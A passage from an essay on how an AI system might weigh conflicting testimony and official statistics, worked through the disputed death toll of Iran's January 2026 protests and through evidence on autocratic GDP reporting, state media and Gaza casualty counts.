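Merdes and colleagues also examine a rival model that allows for systematic liars. In that model, starting beliefs can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. They conclude that neither model solves the problem of establishing trust from testimony alone.

Independent witnesses can correct a bad starting estimate. With the same numbers, three separate witnesses to the killings would raise the system's estimate of the probability that they happened from 5% to 59%. But this works only if the system treats their accounts as independent. If it assumes that villagers who tell the same story must have rehearsed it, their accounts may never change its estimate. The system can also base its starting estimate on other evidence, such as how often people die when police in other countries fire on crowds. It can then try several starting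 estimates and tell the user if the answer depends on which one it uses.

There is also a moral objection to low starting trust. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) defines testimonial injustice as the wrong done to a speaker when prejudice leads a listener to believe her less than she deserves. A system could commit this injustice against a Uyghur farmer or a Baluch shopkeeper without anyone intending it, because official text describes such people as extremists and foreign text rarely quotes them. This is also a mistake about evidence, because the people excluded are often the only witnesses. Goldman notes that a community that excludes some viewpoints may fail to gather relevant facts.

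I think the system should need a reason whenever it trusts a source less. It may trust a witness less because she wasn't there or is repeating what a neighbour told her, but not because of her ethnicity, grammar or lack of an official title. It also shouldn't believe everything a victim says, since a bereaved father may know exactly how his son died and still be wrong about how many others died.

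### "The method can excuse any conclusion"

A clever analyst can find a motive for any statement a source makes. If a ministry denies killings, the analyst can say that it would deny them whether or not they happened, and if it admits them, that it wants to frighten people. Assigning probabilities doesn't prevent this, because an analyst who has already chosen an answer can invent probabilities to match.

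Bayes' rule requires the probabilities an analyst could hold after the outlet's statement, weighted by how likely each statement is, to average out to the starting probability. In the first example, a denial lowers the probability of deaths from 50% to 47.6%, and an admission raises it to 90.9%. The outlet issues a denial 94.5% of the time and an admission 5.5% of the time, so the average is still 50%. An analyst who would become more confident of a massacre whether the outlet denied or admitted it has made a mistake. The system can guard against this by recording its assumptions before it reads the statement and applying them to both sides. If it discounts the ministry's count because the ministry has a motive, it must also consider the exile group's motives.

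Writing down the assumptions isn't enough if the model then ignores them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample size. All the models caught that flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone, but they mostly failed to question it in the discussion. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the figure seemed "unrealistically precise" but still decided to give the source significant weight. Instructions to check the statistics made some models more sceptical of sound figures as well as impossible ones. An exile group or a ministry that publishes very precise numbers could benefit from the same weakness.

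The best way to check the method is to try it on cases that were later settled. Goldman observes that anyone may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. In 2000, most people couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Death tolls sometimes become checkable too, when a government falls, a court opens its files or investigators exhume a grave. Developers could give a system only the reports that were available at the time, record its probabilities and compare them with the later findings. Merdes and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). A system that gave a claim an 80% probability would score 0.04 if the claim was true and 0.64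 if it was false. Lower scores are better, so confident mistakes get the worst scores.

The settled cases aren't a fair sample, because the governments that are best at hiding deaths leave the fewest records. A model's training data may also include the later findings, which the model could then repeat without weighing any sources, so developers need cases settled after that data ends. They should also test the other approaches on the same cases. If a plain list of approved outlets scores just as well, weighing each claim isn't worth the extra work.

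## One case under the four approaches: the count of the dead in Iran's protests of January 2026

Published death tolls for Iran's protests of January 2026 range from about 3,000 to more than 36,500. The figures don't all measure the same thing, and several go back to the same few sources.

### From the first protests to the official total

The protests began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025, over the state of the economy, and reached all 31 provinces. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites credible reports that the killing increased markedly soon after the blackout began on the evening of 8 January. Iran has never let the mission, a panel of experts, into the country.

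Outside counts then climbed quickly. Jamshidi's *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?* (2026) traces many of them to their sources. Jamshidi is a law professor who opposes the American and Israeli war on Iran, and she suspects that some people behind the highest figures wanted to encourage it. HRANA, the news agency of a rights group based in the United States, had counted 50 dead civilians before it raised its figure to 496 on 11 January. Two days later Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, reported at least 734 dead protesters (*At Least 734 Protesters Killed in Iran; IHRNGO Warns of Extrajudicial Executions*, 2026). On the same day Iran International claimed that at least 12,000 people had died. On 14 January Iran Human Rights raised its count to at least 3,428 (*At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*, 2026), and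 CBS reported that the toll might be as high as 20,000.

The government still hadn't given a total. On 17 January Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, acknowledged that "thousands of people" had died. An unnamed official told Reuters the next day that the authorities had verified at least 5,000 deaths, about 500 of them in the security forces, according to Daily Sabah's *Death toll dispute deepens as Iran says 5,000 died in protests* (2026).

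On 21 January the government announced a lower figure, 3,117. It described 2,427 of the dead as innocent civilians and security personnel. According to The National's *More than 3,000 people killed in Iran protests, according to state media*, the statement carried by Press TV described the other 690 only as "other individuals", though other reports say officials called them rioters or terrorists. The foundation that looks after the families of Iran's war dead issued the total, using data from a forensic body under the judiciary (The Express Tribune, 2026).

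Higher figures followed within days. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026), published on 22 January, suggested that about 25,000 people might have died. On 25 January, Time magazine published a count of 30,304 from Amir-Mobarez Parasta, an eye surgeon in Munich, and Iran International raised its figure to more than 36,500. Parasta's *Updated Working Paper* (2026) estimated 33,130 deaths.

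### Official total, documented minimum and estimate

An official total is the number a government presents as complete. A documented minimum is a count of individually recorded cases, so the true total may be higher. An estimate goes beyond the recorded cases, based on a calculation or the word of someone who claims to know the total.

HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* (2026) gives the clearest documented minimum. It covers the first 50 days and records 7,007 deaths: 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children, 76 civilians who weren't protesting, and 207 members of the military and government forces. Another 11,744 cases were still under review.

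| Who gave the figure, and from where | Date in 2026 | Figure | Kind of figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 21 January | 3,117 | Official total | Judiciary's forensic data |
| Iran Human Rights, Norway | 14 January | At least 3,428 protesters | Minimum, mostly from a leaked total | Sources in the health ministry |
| HRANA, United States | February | At least 7,007 | Documented minimum | Cases checked through a network in Iran |
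| Iran International, Britain | 13 January | At least 12,000 | Estimate | Unnamed officials, medical staff and witnesses |
| CBS, United States | 14 January | 12,000 to 20,000 | Estimate | Two unnamed people passing on others' figures |
| Iran Human Rights, Norway | 22 January | About 25,000 | Estimate | Past under-reporting of executions |
| Parasta, Germany | Data to 23 January | 33,130 | Estimate | Reported hospital deaths plus two assumptions |
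| Iran International, Britain | 25 January | More than 36,500 | Estimate | Unnamed sources and unpublished documents |

Some of these figures can be true at the same time. If 10,000 people died, both rights groups' minimums would be correct, although one is about twice the other. The official total would be far too low, and both of Iran International's figures would be too high.

The figures also cover different people and dates. HRANA's count includes security forces, while Iran Human Rights' count doesn't. Most of the 3,428 died in five days, and Iran International's two figures cover only 8 and 9 January.

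HRANA's count rose because checking takes time. *'Unprecedented mass killing'* (Walden, 2026) describes how the group compares a video of gunfire with separate reports from the same place and asks which weapons people heard or saw. Iran Human Rights normally requires documents and at least two independent, direct sources. It stopped its regular updates at 3,428 because it couldn't check cases fast enough, and its director said verifying all the deaths could take years. Families also face threats if they talk. A documented minimum can therefore remain far below the actual death toll long after phone service returns.

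It would still be a mistake to add HRANA's cases under review to its confirmed deaths and call the sum, 18,751, a count. On 27 January, the group had confirmed 6,126 deaths and was investigating 17,091 other cases, according to Al-Monitor's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* (2026). A week later, the figures were 6,872 and 11,280. The number of cases under investigation had fallen by 5,811 while confirmed deaths had risen by only 746, so at least 5,000 cases had left the review without becoming confirmed deaths. Some may have been duplicates.

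### Which figures share an origin

Iran Human Rights raised its count from 734 to 3,428 by using an estimate from sources in Iran's health ministry, not by doing four times as much casework. The group said these sources put the dead of 8 to 12 January at around 3,500, including state forces. It subtracted the 121 deaths that state media had reported among those forces and got 3,379 protesters. That result is approximate because the 3,500 was a round number. The group said hospital and morgue documents supported its figure.

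The Norwegian figure and the official total may both come from state records, so their closeness is weak evidence that either is complete. If the leak was accurate, though, the health ministry had registered more deaths in five days than the government later admitted for the whole period.

Leaks from the health ministry contradict each other. Two unnamed senior ministry officials gave Time figures similar to Parasta's count, more than eight times the 3,500 that the ministry's sources had given Iran Human Rights. Iran International's 36,500 also came from unnamed officials, who described counts by several state bodies. A system that treated all leaked ministry data as one kind of evidence would have to accept both 3,500 and 30,000.

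The reports behind the figures of 12,000 and 20,000 are even harder to separate. Iran International said it had sources close to the Supreme National Security Council, in the presidential office and in the Revolutionary Guards. It reached its figure after two days of review and didn't publish the data. CBS cited that figure the next day and added two anonymous sources of its own. One, in Iran, said activist groups believed at least 12,000 people had died, and possibly 20,000. The other, in Washington, had heard an estimate of 10,000 to 12,000 from someone in Iran. Neither source had counted the dead, and Jamshidi couldn't tell whether the activist groups were the same medical network that supplied Parasta.

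By then the range was also appearing in official documents. A British briefing, *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026), put the dead at about 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January, the same range as CBS. That may be a coincidence, but a chatbot that found both pages shouldn't count them as two pieces of evidence without checking whether they share a source.

The UN's name also makes some figures look more independent than they are. In March the fact-finding mission quoted "a credible human rights organization" for a toll of over 7,000, and the breakdown closely matches HRANA's. In January Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, gave a toll of 5,000 or more and said doctors' reports suggested it might reach 20,000. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran protest deaths seen rising with one estimate topping 20,000* presented this as a warning from the United Nations,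 but she was passing on what others had told her, not the result of a UN count.

Two of the highest estimates depend partly on the government's own number. Iran Human Rights noted that over five years the authorities had announced an average of only 12% of the executions it recorded. If they had under-reported protest deaths to the same degree, the official count of 3,117 would imply about 26,000 deaths, which the group gave as "around 25,000". But executions in prisons may be much easier or much harder to hide than killings in the street. Doctors quoted by The Guardian similarly thought that officials had registered less than a tenth of the deaths, and arrived at more than 30,000.

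The group stated its assumption, but two days later DW's *Protests in Iran* (2026) left it out, reporting that Iran Human Rights "estimates that there have been more than 25,000 deaths".

### Parasta's hospital figures and a Tehran morgue

Parasta's paper is the most detailed attempt at a national estimate. Eight coordinators inside Iran collected figures from hospital staff and kept the smaller when they received two for the same thing. The deaths reported for 16 named cities add up to 25,654. Adding 4,650 for "other cities" gives the 30,304 that Time published.

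For his own estimate, Parasta replaced the 4,650 with a smaller number, 30% of Tehran's deaths, or 2,506. He then assumed that hospitals had missed 15% of all deaths:

(25,654 + 2,506) / 0.85 ≈ 33,130

He calls this a conservative lower bound. The first assumption is cautious, but the second adds almost 5,000 deaths that nobody reported, and a true lower bound wouldn't include them. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the hospital figures, because the paper doesn't include the names of victims or hospitals. The paper also appeared on the website of a party that supports Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, and Jamshidi couldn't confirm that Parasta wrote it.

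The paper puts Tehran's deaths at 8,354. State television mistakenly made a separate check possible on 18 January, when it broadcast a report from the Kahrizak morgue, south of the city, to rebut claims based on the serial numbers on body bags. The report confirmed that the morgue numbers bodies consecutively through the year and showed the number 11,607 on a body from 7 January. Factnameh (2026), a fact-checking site, found 12,554 in a video dated 9 January. That is 947 bodies in two days. The morgue normally receives 40 to 50 a day, so this was about 850 more than usual.

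That one morgue would account for more than a quarter of the official national total. This doesn't settle whether 8,354 people died in Tehran, because bodies could have arrived later or gone elsewhere. By mid-February the Kurdish rights group Hengaw had identified by name only 330 people killed in Tehran Province, according to Hands Off Cain's *IRAN* (2026). All three figures could be correct, but only the names and the serial numbers can be inspected.

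### What the government's admission establishes

The official total is good evidence that about 3,000 people died. *A Name-Based Reckoning*, by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC, reports that the government has published most of the names, with fathers' names and parts of national identity numbers. Inventing thousands of such entries would be risky because relatives and neighbours could expose them. The government had a motive to admit a large number, since it blamed the deaths on terrorists backed by the United States and Israel. But its opponents, who have no interest in supporting that story, also say that more than 3,000 people died.

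The admission doesn't show that only 3,117 people died. HRANA has published 4,555 names, so the official total is too low if even seven in ten of them are genuine. NIAC subtracts 3,117 from 4,555 and describes the result, 1,438, as additional identified people. That is the minimum number of HRANA's names that are missing from the government's list. The fewer names the two lists share, the more are missing.

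The broadcaster Iran International says in *Thousands of protest deaths missing from Iran’s official tally* (2026) that it documented more than 6,000 deaths missing from the official list of 2,986 names. If both lists are accurate and the broadcaster matched the names correctly, at least about 9,000 people died. Matching errors would lower that figure, and Iran International had already published a much higher toll before it made this claim.

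Some evidence also supports a number near the official one. The journalist Mashallah Shamsolvaezin compared burials on the days in question with normal mortality and estimated about 3,000 deaths, according to NIAC's *Deeply Conflicting Casualty Figures Continue to Shape the Narrative* (2026). His method could miss anyone whose burial the authorities didn't register. The UN mission heard of officials threatening to bury people in unidentified places, and of a family that tried to bury a relative in its own yard because it feared security forces would take the body.

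The admission also doesn't establish who killed whom. The commander of the police special forces said police had used no firearms against protesters, but witnesses told the mission they saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds. The official categories are doubtful too. Relatives told DW that officials made families sign statements saying their dead relatives had belonged to the Basij, a militia under the Revolutionary Guards, and that families who refused had to pay for the body. Each signed statement could move a dead protester into the group of 2,427 without changing the total of 3,117.

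### How the count stands in late 2026

Iran Human Rights stopped its updates in January, and HRANA published its last count a few days before the war began on 28 February. Jamshidi noted in mid-2026 that neither group had published an update for months. HRANA's count of 7,007 deaths remains the highest detailed count of individual cases.

In March the UN mission said that the scale of the killing, the blackout and Iran's refusal of access made precise estimates difficult. Its September report concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that the abuses included crimes against humanity. The UN's summary, which Global Issues republished as *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), gives a minimum of 221 children killed but no overall total. The figure for children is close to HRANA's 236, but the two counts may not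 be independent because the mission also uses information from rights groups.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate unrecorded deaths from the overlap between lists. Parasta wrote in January that this wasn't possible because nobody had independent lists that could be linked. HRANA and the government have since published names, which removes part of that obstacle, but any estimate from those names would still depend on how people came to be missing from each list.

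### Four answers to the same question

Suppose a user now asks how many people died in the protests. A system that follows the local authority would answer:

> 3,117 people died. Of these, 2,427 were civilians and members of the security forces, killed by terrorists whom the United States and Israel supported. The other 690 were terrorists.

A system with AFP and Time on its approved list might answer:

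AFP reported on 3 February that the rights group HRANA had verified 6,872 deaths. Time reported in January that about 30,000 people may have died.

A system that reports every side would answer:

The government says 3,117 people died. HRANA, a rights group in the United States, has confirmed 7,007 deaths, and Iran International, an exile broadcaster, says security forces killed more than 36,500 people. I found no independent verification of any of these totals.

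A system that weighs each claim would answer:

At least about 3,000 people died, as the government admits. The toll is probably at least 7,000, because HRANA checks cases individually and has published 4,555 names. Figures of 12,000 or more could be right, but the public evidence doesn't establish them because they depend on unnamed sources or untested assumptions.

The official answer is the most precise but the hardest to defend. It presents a minimum death count as the total, and it repeats the government's account of who did the killing, which is supported by much weaker evidence.

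If an AI system relies on a list of approved outlets, its answer depends on which outlets are listed. With AFP alone, the highest count would be 6,872. Adding Time would include a number ten times the official one, credited to a respected magazine that got it from Parasta and two unnamed officials. Excluding state media would leave out the television report that helped Factnameh count bodies at Kahrizak, but not the official total, which AFP also reports.

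Each attributed claim in the third answer is accurate, but a reader who takes the midpoint of the lowest and highest figures will settle on about 19,800 deaths. When Iran International's figure was 12,000, the same reader would have settled on about 7,600. The broadcaster could move the midpoint by about 12,000 deaths without showing anyone a new document. AFP's report of 27 January handled this better than a bare list would, because it separated HRANA's confirmed deaths from its open cases and said that the 36,500 figure couldn't immediately be verified.

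The weighed answer gives the user the most information about the evidence, but it relies heavily on HRANA. If the group's network accepts false reports or counts people twice, "probably at least 7,000" is too confident. If 30,000 people did die, the answer isn't strictly false, but many readers will come away with a number far too low. The system can't remove that risk by choosing a figure in the middle.

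The approaches would have differed even more on 14 January. The government had published no total, so a system that followed it could have reported only scattered deaths among the security forces. A system that relied on a list of sources including CBS would have answered up to 20,000. A system that weighed the claims could have supported only a minimum in the thousands, with less confidence than now, because it would have depended on one leak from the health ministry.

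A question about Mashhad alone is still harder, because the government's announcement divided the dead by category, not by city. Parasta's paper reports 2,893 hospital deaths there. *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim* (Salari, 2026) says a medical worker told Amnesty International that one hospital received the bodies of 150 young protesters on the night of 9 January. One witness at one hospital can't confirm a total for the city, but the account is a reason to doubt any figure well below 150. HRANA lists locations where it can, so a system could count the names from Mashhad and report the result as a minimum, which would be more useful than dividing a disputed national total by population.

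The choice between the four answers depends largely on how accurate each kind of source has been in the past. The official figure would deserve more weight if governments that control the press had usually counted their dead honestly. If later investigations had often overturned careful counts by exile groups, HRANA's figure would deserve less. Foreign newsrooms' records should be checked too, since they gave the 20,000 and 30,000 figures much of their credibility. The choice also depends on whether a model that retrieves all these pages can distinguish a list of names from a number that one anonymous source heard from another.

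## How accurate official accounts and state media have proved

To test an official figure, researchers need a second measure of the same thing that the government doesn't control. For economic growth, they can use satellite images of each country's lights at night, and for the war dead of Gaza they have several such measures. They seldom have one for killings in places that outsiders couldn't enter, and those are often the figures a user most wants to check.

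### Economic growth and night-time light

Governments of all kinds like to report growth, and in an autocracy few people can safely contradict them. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute cites an extreme case in which the Soviet authorities executed the officials who ran the 1937 census because its results were unwelcome.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for exaggeration by comparing the GDP that 184 countries reported from 1992 to 2013 with the brightness of their lights at night. Places generally get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office can't easily fake the satellite images that record the light.

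The comparison depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. If light tracked output equally well everywhere and all governments reported honestly, the elasticity would be the same in autocracies and democracies. Martinez found that it was larger in autocracies. In an invented example, a 10% increase in light might go with 3% reported growth in a democracy and about 4% in an autocracy. Either output grows more in autocracies for the same percentage increase in light, or their governments exaggerate growth.

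Martinez tested the first explanation by allowing for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the capacity of statistical offices, but the gap remained. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% becomes a reported 2.7%. After ten years, an economy would look about 7% bigger than it was.

The timing of the gap between reported GDP growth and growth in night-time light is better evidence of exaggeration than its size. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez found that the gap widened in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid and so had less reason to look poor. Unusual street lighting wouldn't explain why the gap widens before elections. Martinez also told the Harris School of Public Policy that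 autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can verify, such as international trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no third party records.

Night lights are a poor measure of output from farming and in thinly populated areas, and their relationship with output varies from place to place. Some difference between autocracies and democracies that Martinez didn't measure could therefore explain part of the gap. Democracies may also be an unreliable baseline, because Chan and colleagues, who also used night lights, found that democratic governments over-report growth. They found that an overstatement of around 1% goes with a 0.5% increase in voters' support for the incumbent. If democracies do over-report growth, the 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do, and the total exaggeration by autocracies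 is larger.

The estimate is also an average, so an AI system that divided every autocracy's reported growth rate by 1.35 would underestimate growth in countries with honest statistics and still overestimate it in those that exaggerate most. But even figures exaggerated by a third are informative. An autocracy that reports 8% growth has probably grown faster than one that reports 2%.

### Russian television and Chinese newspapers

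State media can report a fact accurately and still mislead people about its cause. For *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News* (2019), the political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal studied daily news reports from Russia's largest state-owned television network. They reasoned that censoring bad economic news would work poorly, because viewers know their own wages and what food costs. They found that the network reported bad news but blamed it on external causes, and credited Russian politicians with good news. It did this more at sensitive times, such as elections and protests.

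Suppose the network reports that inflation has reached 12% because of foreign sanctions. A system could take the 12% fairly seriously, since people who buy groceries would notice a wildly false number, but it should look elsewhere for the cause. It shouldn't give the same trust to the network's report of losses at the front, because viewers can't check those against their own spending. Rozenas and Stukal studied how the network explained the economy, so their results don't show how accurate it is on subjects where censorship is easier.

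*Media Bias in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2018) compares Chinese newspapers from 1981 to 2011, all of them government-owned. It measures a newspaper's bias by how much government mouthpiece content it carried relative to commercial content. Newspapers owned by lower levels of government were less biased and turned to commercial publishing earlier. When a reform forced some newspapers to close, the rest specialised, some in propaganda and others in commercial content. VoxDev's summary of the research, *Prosperity without freedom?*, notes that China had the world's largest newspaper market despite some of the tightest press controls.

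A 2016 version of the study, also called *Media Bias in China*, compared 117 newspapers and found that the commercial ones carried less mouthpiece material but no more information that would help readers hold officials to account. In a 2014 version, *Media Bias in Autocracies*, which covered 110 newspapers, the more biased papers reported more on corruption and disasters. Qin and colleagues connect this with monitoring, since senior leaders want to know what officials below them are doing and the papers closest to the party help them find out.

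So a party newspaper may be a better source than a city tabloid on bribery of county officials or mine collapses, but a poor one on bribery in the Politburo. Even its coverage of county officials is probably selective, because exposing an official is safest once someone senior has decided to punish them. Qin and colleagues measured what newspapers covered and didn't check whether the articles were true. Their data also end before Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, and the party has since tightened its control of the press.

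In both countries, state media were most informative when the audience would notice a lie or when senior officials needed facts about junior officials, and least informative about who was to blame.

### The Gaza Health Ministry

Distrust of a local authority can also lead people to dismiss the best available evidence. Hamas, which the United States and the European Union classify as a terrorist organisation, administers Gaza's ministries. It has a motive to report many deaths, since a high toll increases foreign pressure on Israel. Israel long questioned the Health Ministry's figures on the grounds that Hamas ran it.

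In January 2026 Israeli media cited senior officers as saying the military accepted a death toll of around 70,000, according to Reuters (2026). The army then said the published details "do not reflect official IDF data", according to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*. An article republished by the Stop the War Coalition, a British campaign group that opposes Israel's war, cites a January 2024 report that Israeli intelligence had spied on ministry staff to test the ministry's data, found the data accurate and begun using them in internal briefings.

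The ministry publishes names, ages, sexes and identity numbers, which makes its count unusually easy to test. Researchers have done so in two main ways.

### Estimating deaths that no list recorded

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. It uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases appear on none of them.

Suppose a hospital lists 60 dead, volunteers collect 50 names from online obituaries, and 30 names appear on both lists. The hospital recorded 30 of the 50 people in the obituaries, or 60%. If it also recorded 60% of everyone who died, its 60 names imply 100 deaths. In symbols:

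N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of names on both, and N is the estimated total. Together the lists name 80 different people, so an estimated 20 died without appearing on either.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind this formula. The population must stay the same between lists, every death must have the same chance of being recorded, being on one list must not affect a death's chance of being on the other, and there must be no mistakes in matching names. Small failures of these assumptions change the estimate a lot. If the families who reach a hospital are also the ones who post obituaries, the overlap might be 40, and the estimate drops to 75. If misspelt names hide some matches and the overlap appears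 to be 20, the estimate rises to 150.

Protests raise the same difficulties. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges that two of its lists drew on social media, and that possibly none of its lists had enough coverage to detect deaths in smaller towns. Anyone who combined Iran's official list of names with exile groups' lists would face both problems.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists of deaths from 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024. Hospitals had recorded 22,347 identified dead, an online ministry survey had 7,581, and social media obituaries had 3,190. The hospital and survey lists shared 2,126 names. Multiplying the sizes of those two lists and dividing by the number of shared names gives an estimate of about 79,700 deaths, but that is probably too high, because families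 had more reason to complete the survey if a hospital had missed their relative. With a third list, statisticians can allow for such links between pairs of lists. Jamaluddine and colleagues averaged several models and estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries, with a 95% interval from 55,298 to 78,525.

The ministry's total for the period was 37,877, which is 41% below the estimate, so the estimate is about 70% above the ministry's total. Dulce Rubio and colleagues reanalysed the same lists, treating missing ages and dates differently, and got 59,441. They put the excess over official statistics at about 26%, but the ministry's total is 36% below their estimate.

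Neither analysis could show whether the ministry had invented deaths, because two of the three lists came from the ministry and capture-recapture assumes that everyone on a list really died. If the lists had contained thousands of false names, the method would have used them to estimate thousands more deaths.

### Asking households directly

A survey avoids that problem because it doesn't use the ministry's lists. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), interviewers visited 2,000 households around New Year 2025. One member of each household named everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, then said what had happened to each person. Asking in that order made it harder to add a dead cousin from another household. The respondents listed 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently.

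Spagat and colleagues weighted their sample to match Gaza's prewar population and estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with a 95% interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had reported about 49,090, or 35% fewer. The two sources were much closer on the share of women, children and people over 64, who made up 56.2% of violent deaths in the survey and 54.0% in the ministry's figures.

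The survey also contradicted some much higher claims. It found about 8,500 more deaths from disease and other non-violent causes than would be expected in peacetime. One earlier projection had put such deaths at four times the number of violent ones, and a group of physicians had claimed more than 62,000 deaths from starvation. Conditions worsened after the survey, and its estimate doesn't cover the famine in Gaza City later in 2025.

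Several gaps could have made the estimate of violent deaths too low. The interviewers couldn't find households in which everyone had died. They couldn't enter Gaza City, Rafah or the north, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas. They also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

Other problems could have made it too high. Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin reanalysed the data. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, a press release from the university, they found that one team of interviewers had recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths and that sampling areas overlapped. They also suspected that families split by the war had reported the same death twice.

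Spagat and colleagues had already disclosed that one team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and explained that it had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without that team, their estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval from 54,100 to 74,100. This is only a partial answer, because leaving out one team doesn't fix a sample that is unrepresentative in other ways, and shelters that favour bereaved families are a legitimate reason to worry about the sample.

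Still, the criticism casts more doubt on the figure of 75,200 than on the ministry. The survey's estimate would have to be more than 50% too high for the corrected figure to fall below the ministry's count. I'd therefore treat 75,200 as uncertain and the charge of large-scale inflation as poorly supported. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, also cite several studies that found no systematic over-reporting by the ministry.

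Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues handle a disputed count by writing the true number of deaths as D = R/p, where R is the reported number and p is the reporting rate. The authority is undercounting if p is below 1 and exaggerating if p is above 1. With a rate of 0.65, the ministry's count of 49,090 becomes about 75,500. They use a range of values for p so that the estimate of D reflects uncertainty about the reporting.

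### Errors in the lists

The ministry's critics were right that some of its records were flawed. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, the first list, from October 2023, was highly accurate, but later ones had missing ages and invalid identity numbers. The Jewish Chronicle reported that in 2024 the ministry said 11,371 of its records lacked an identity number, a full name or a date. The ministry had also counted some deaths based on "reliable media sources" that it did not name.

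The most serious challenge came in the spring of 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the ministry's March list omitted, without notice, about 3,400 people it had listed in August and October 2024, including at least 1,000 children. Critics suspected the ministry of padding the earlier lists.

Sky News linked many of the errors to the online form. The ministry had published some families' reports before a judicial review confirmed them, and an official, Zaher al-Wahidi, said it began requiring confirmation only in October 2024. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that some of the people the ministry later removed from its lists had died of natural causes and others were alive in prison. Spagat told Sky News that this made him "downgrade the quality of the earlier lists".

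Al-Wahidi called the changes "revision and verification", according to The Jerusalem Post. Iraq Body Count's *Gaza’s victim details and victim deniers*, a reply from a group that has long recorded war deaths, gives two ordinary reasons why identity numbers change. Clerks mistype them, and hospitals assign temporary ones to unidentified remains. It adds that more adults than children left the lists or had their details changed, which weakens the accusation that the ministry added children to win sympathy.

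According to JNS, Sky News counted 3,952 names that the ministry had removed since the war began. The household survey estimated 26,000 more deaths than the official count, so the removed names would be few by comparison even if all of them had been invented.

The lists later improved. Gabriel Epstein (2026), an analyst at the US-based Israel Policy Forum, examined a version that ran to 10 November 2025 and had 68,820 entries after he removed duplicates. He found only 24 duplicates and 38 entries with faulty identity numbers, according to *Israeli Analysis Affirms Gaza Health Ministry’s Official Palestinian Death Count* (2026), a blog's repost of a report on the newspaper Haaretz's own check. Epstein once doubted the lists but now thinks they may slightly undercount the dead. A valid identity number shows that a person existed, but establishing that the war killed them requires other evidence.

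### How many of the dead were civilians

The Gaza Health Ministry doesn't distinguish fighters from civilians, so its total doesn't show how many of each died. Shortly before the October 2025 ceasefire, Israel said it had killed at least 22,000 fighters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war*. If that number and a total of 70,000 are both right, about 31% of the dead were fighters.

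Critics cite the ages and sexes of the listed dead to argue that the ministry's figures hide many fighters. JNS cites an analysis by HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, which found that 72% of the listed dead aged 13 to 55 were male. If the war had killed people at random, the share would be close to half, so men faced more danger. Some were fighting, but civilian men may also have gone out more often to find food or dig people out of rubble, and the list doesn't show which of the dead were fighters.

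The same data make the Israeli figure look high. Sky News found that men aged 18 to 60 were 44% of the deaths on the March 2025 list. If that share held for 70,000 deaths, about 30,800 of the dead were men in that age range, and 22,000 fighters would be more than two-thirds of them. This doesn't disprove Israel's figure, which may include teenage fighters or men whose bodies nobody recovered. An AI system can give the ministry's total with some confidence, but it shouldn't write "70,000 civilians", and it should attribute any number of fighters to whoever supplied it.

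### When official figures deserve trust

These cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest what a system should look for in an official figure.

An authority's stake in a figure is a useful first clue to which way it would lie, but an AI system still needs evidence that it has lied. That stake predicts the extra growth that autocracies report before elections. In Gaza it would have predicted an inflated death toll, but the best estimates suggest an undercount, probably because collapsing hospitals and buried bodies affected the count more than Hamas's motives did.

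Outside checks seem to matter more. Autocracies that inflate their public investment figures don't inflate their trade figures, and Russian television reported price rises that viewers could see for themselves. Gaza's ministry published identity numbers from a population register that Israel, its main accuser, also holds and could check. A check doesn't have to take place to have an effect, as long as officials believe it could. When a government bars investigators, an AI system should trust that government's figures less on the subjects they wanted to investigate.

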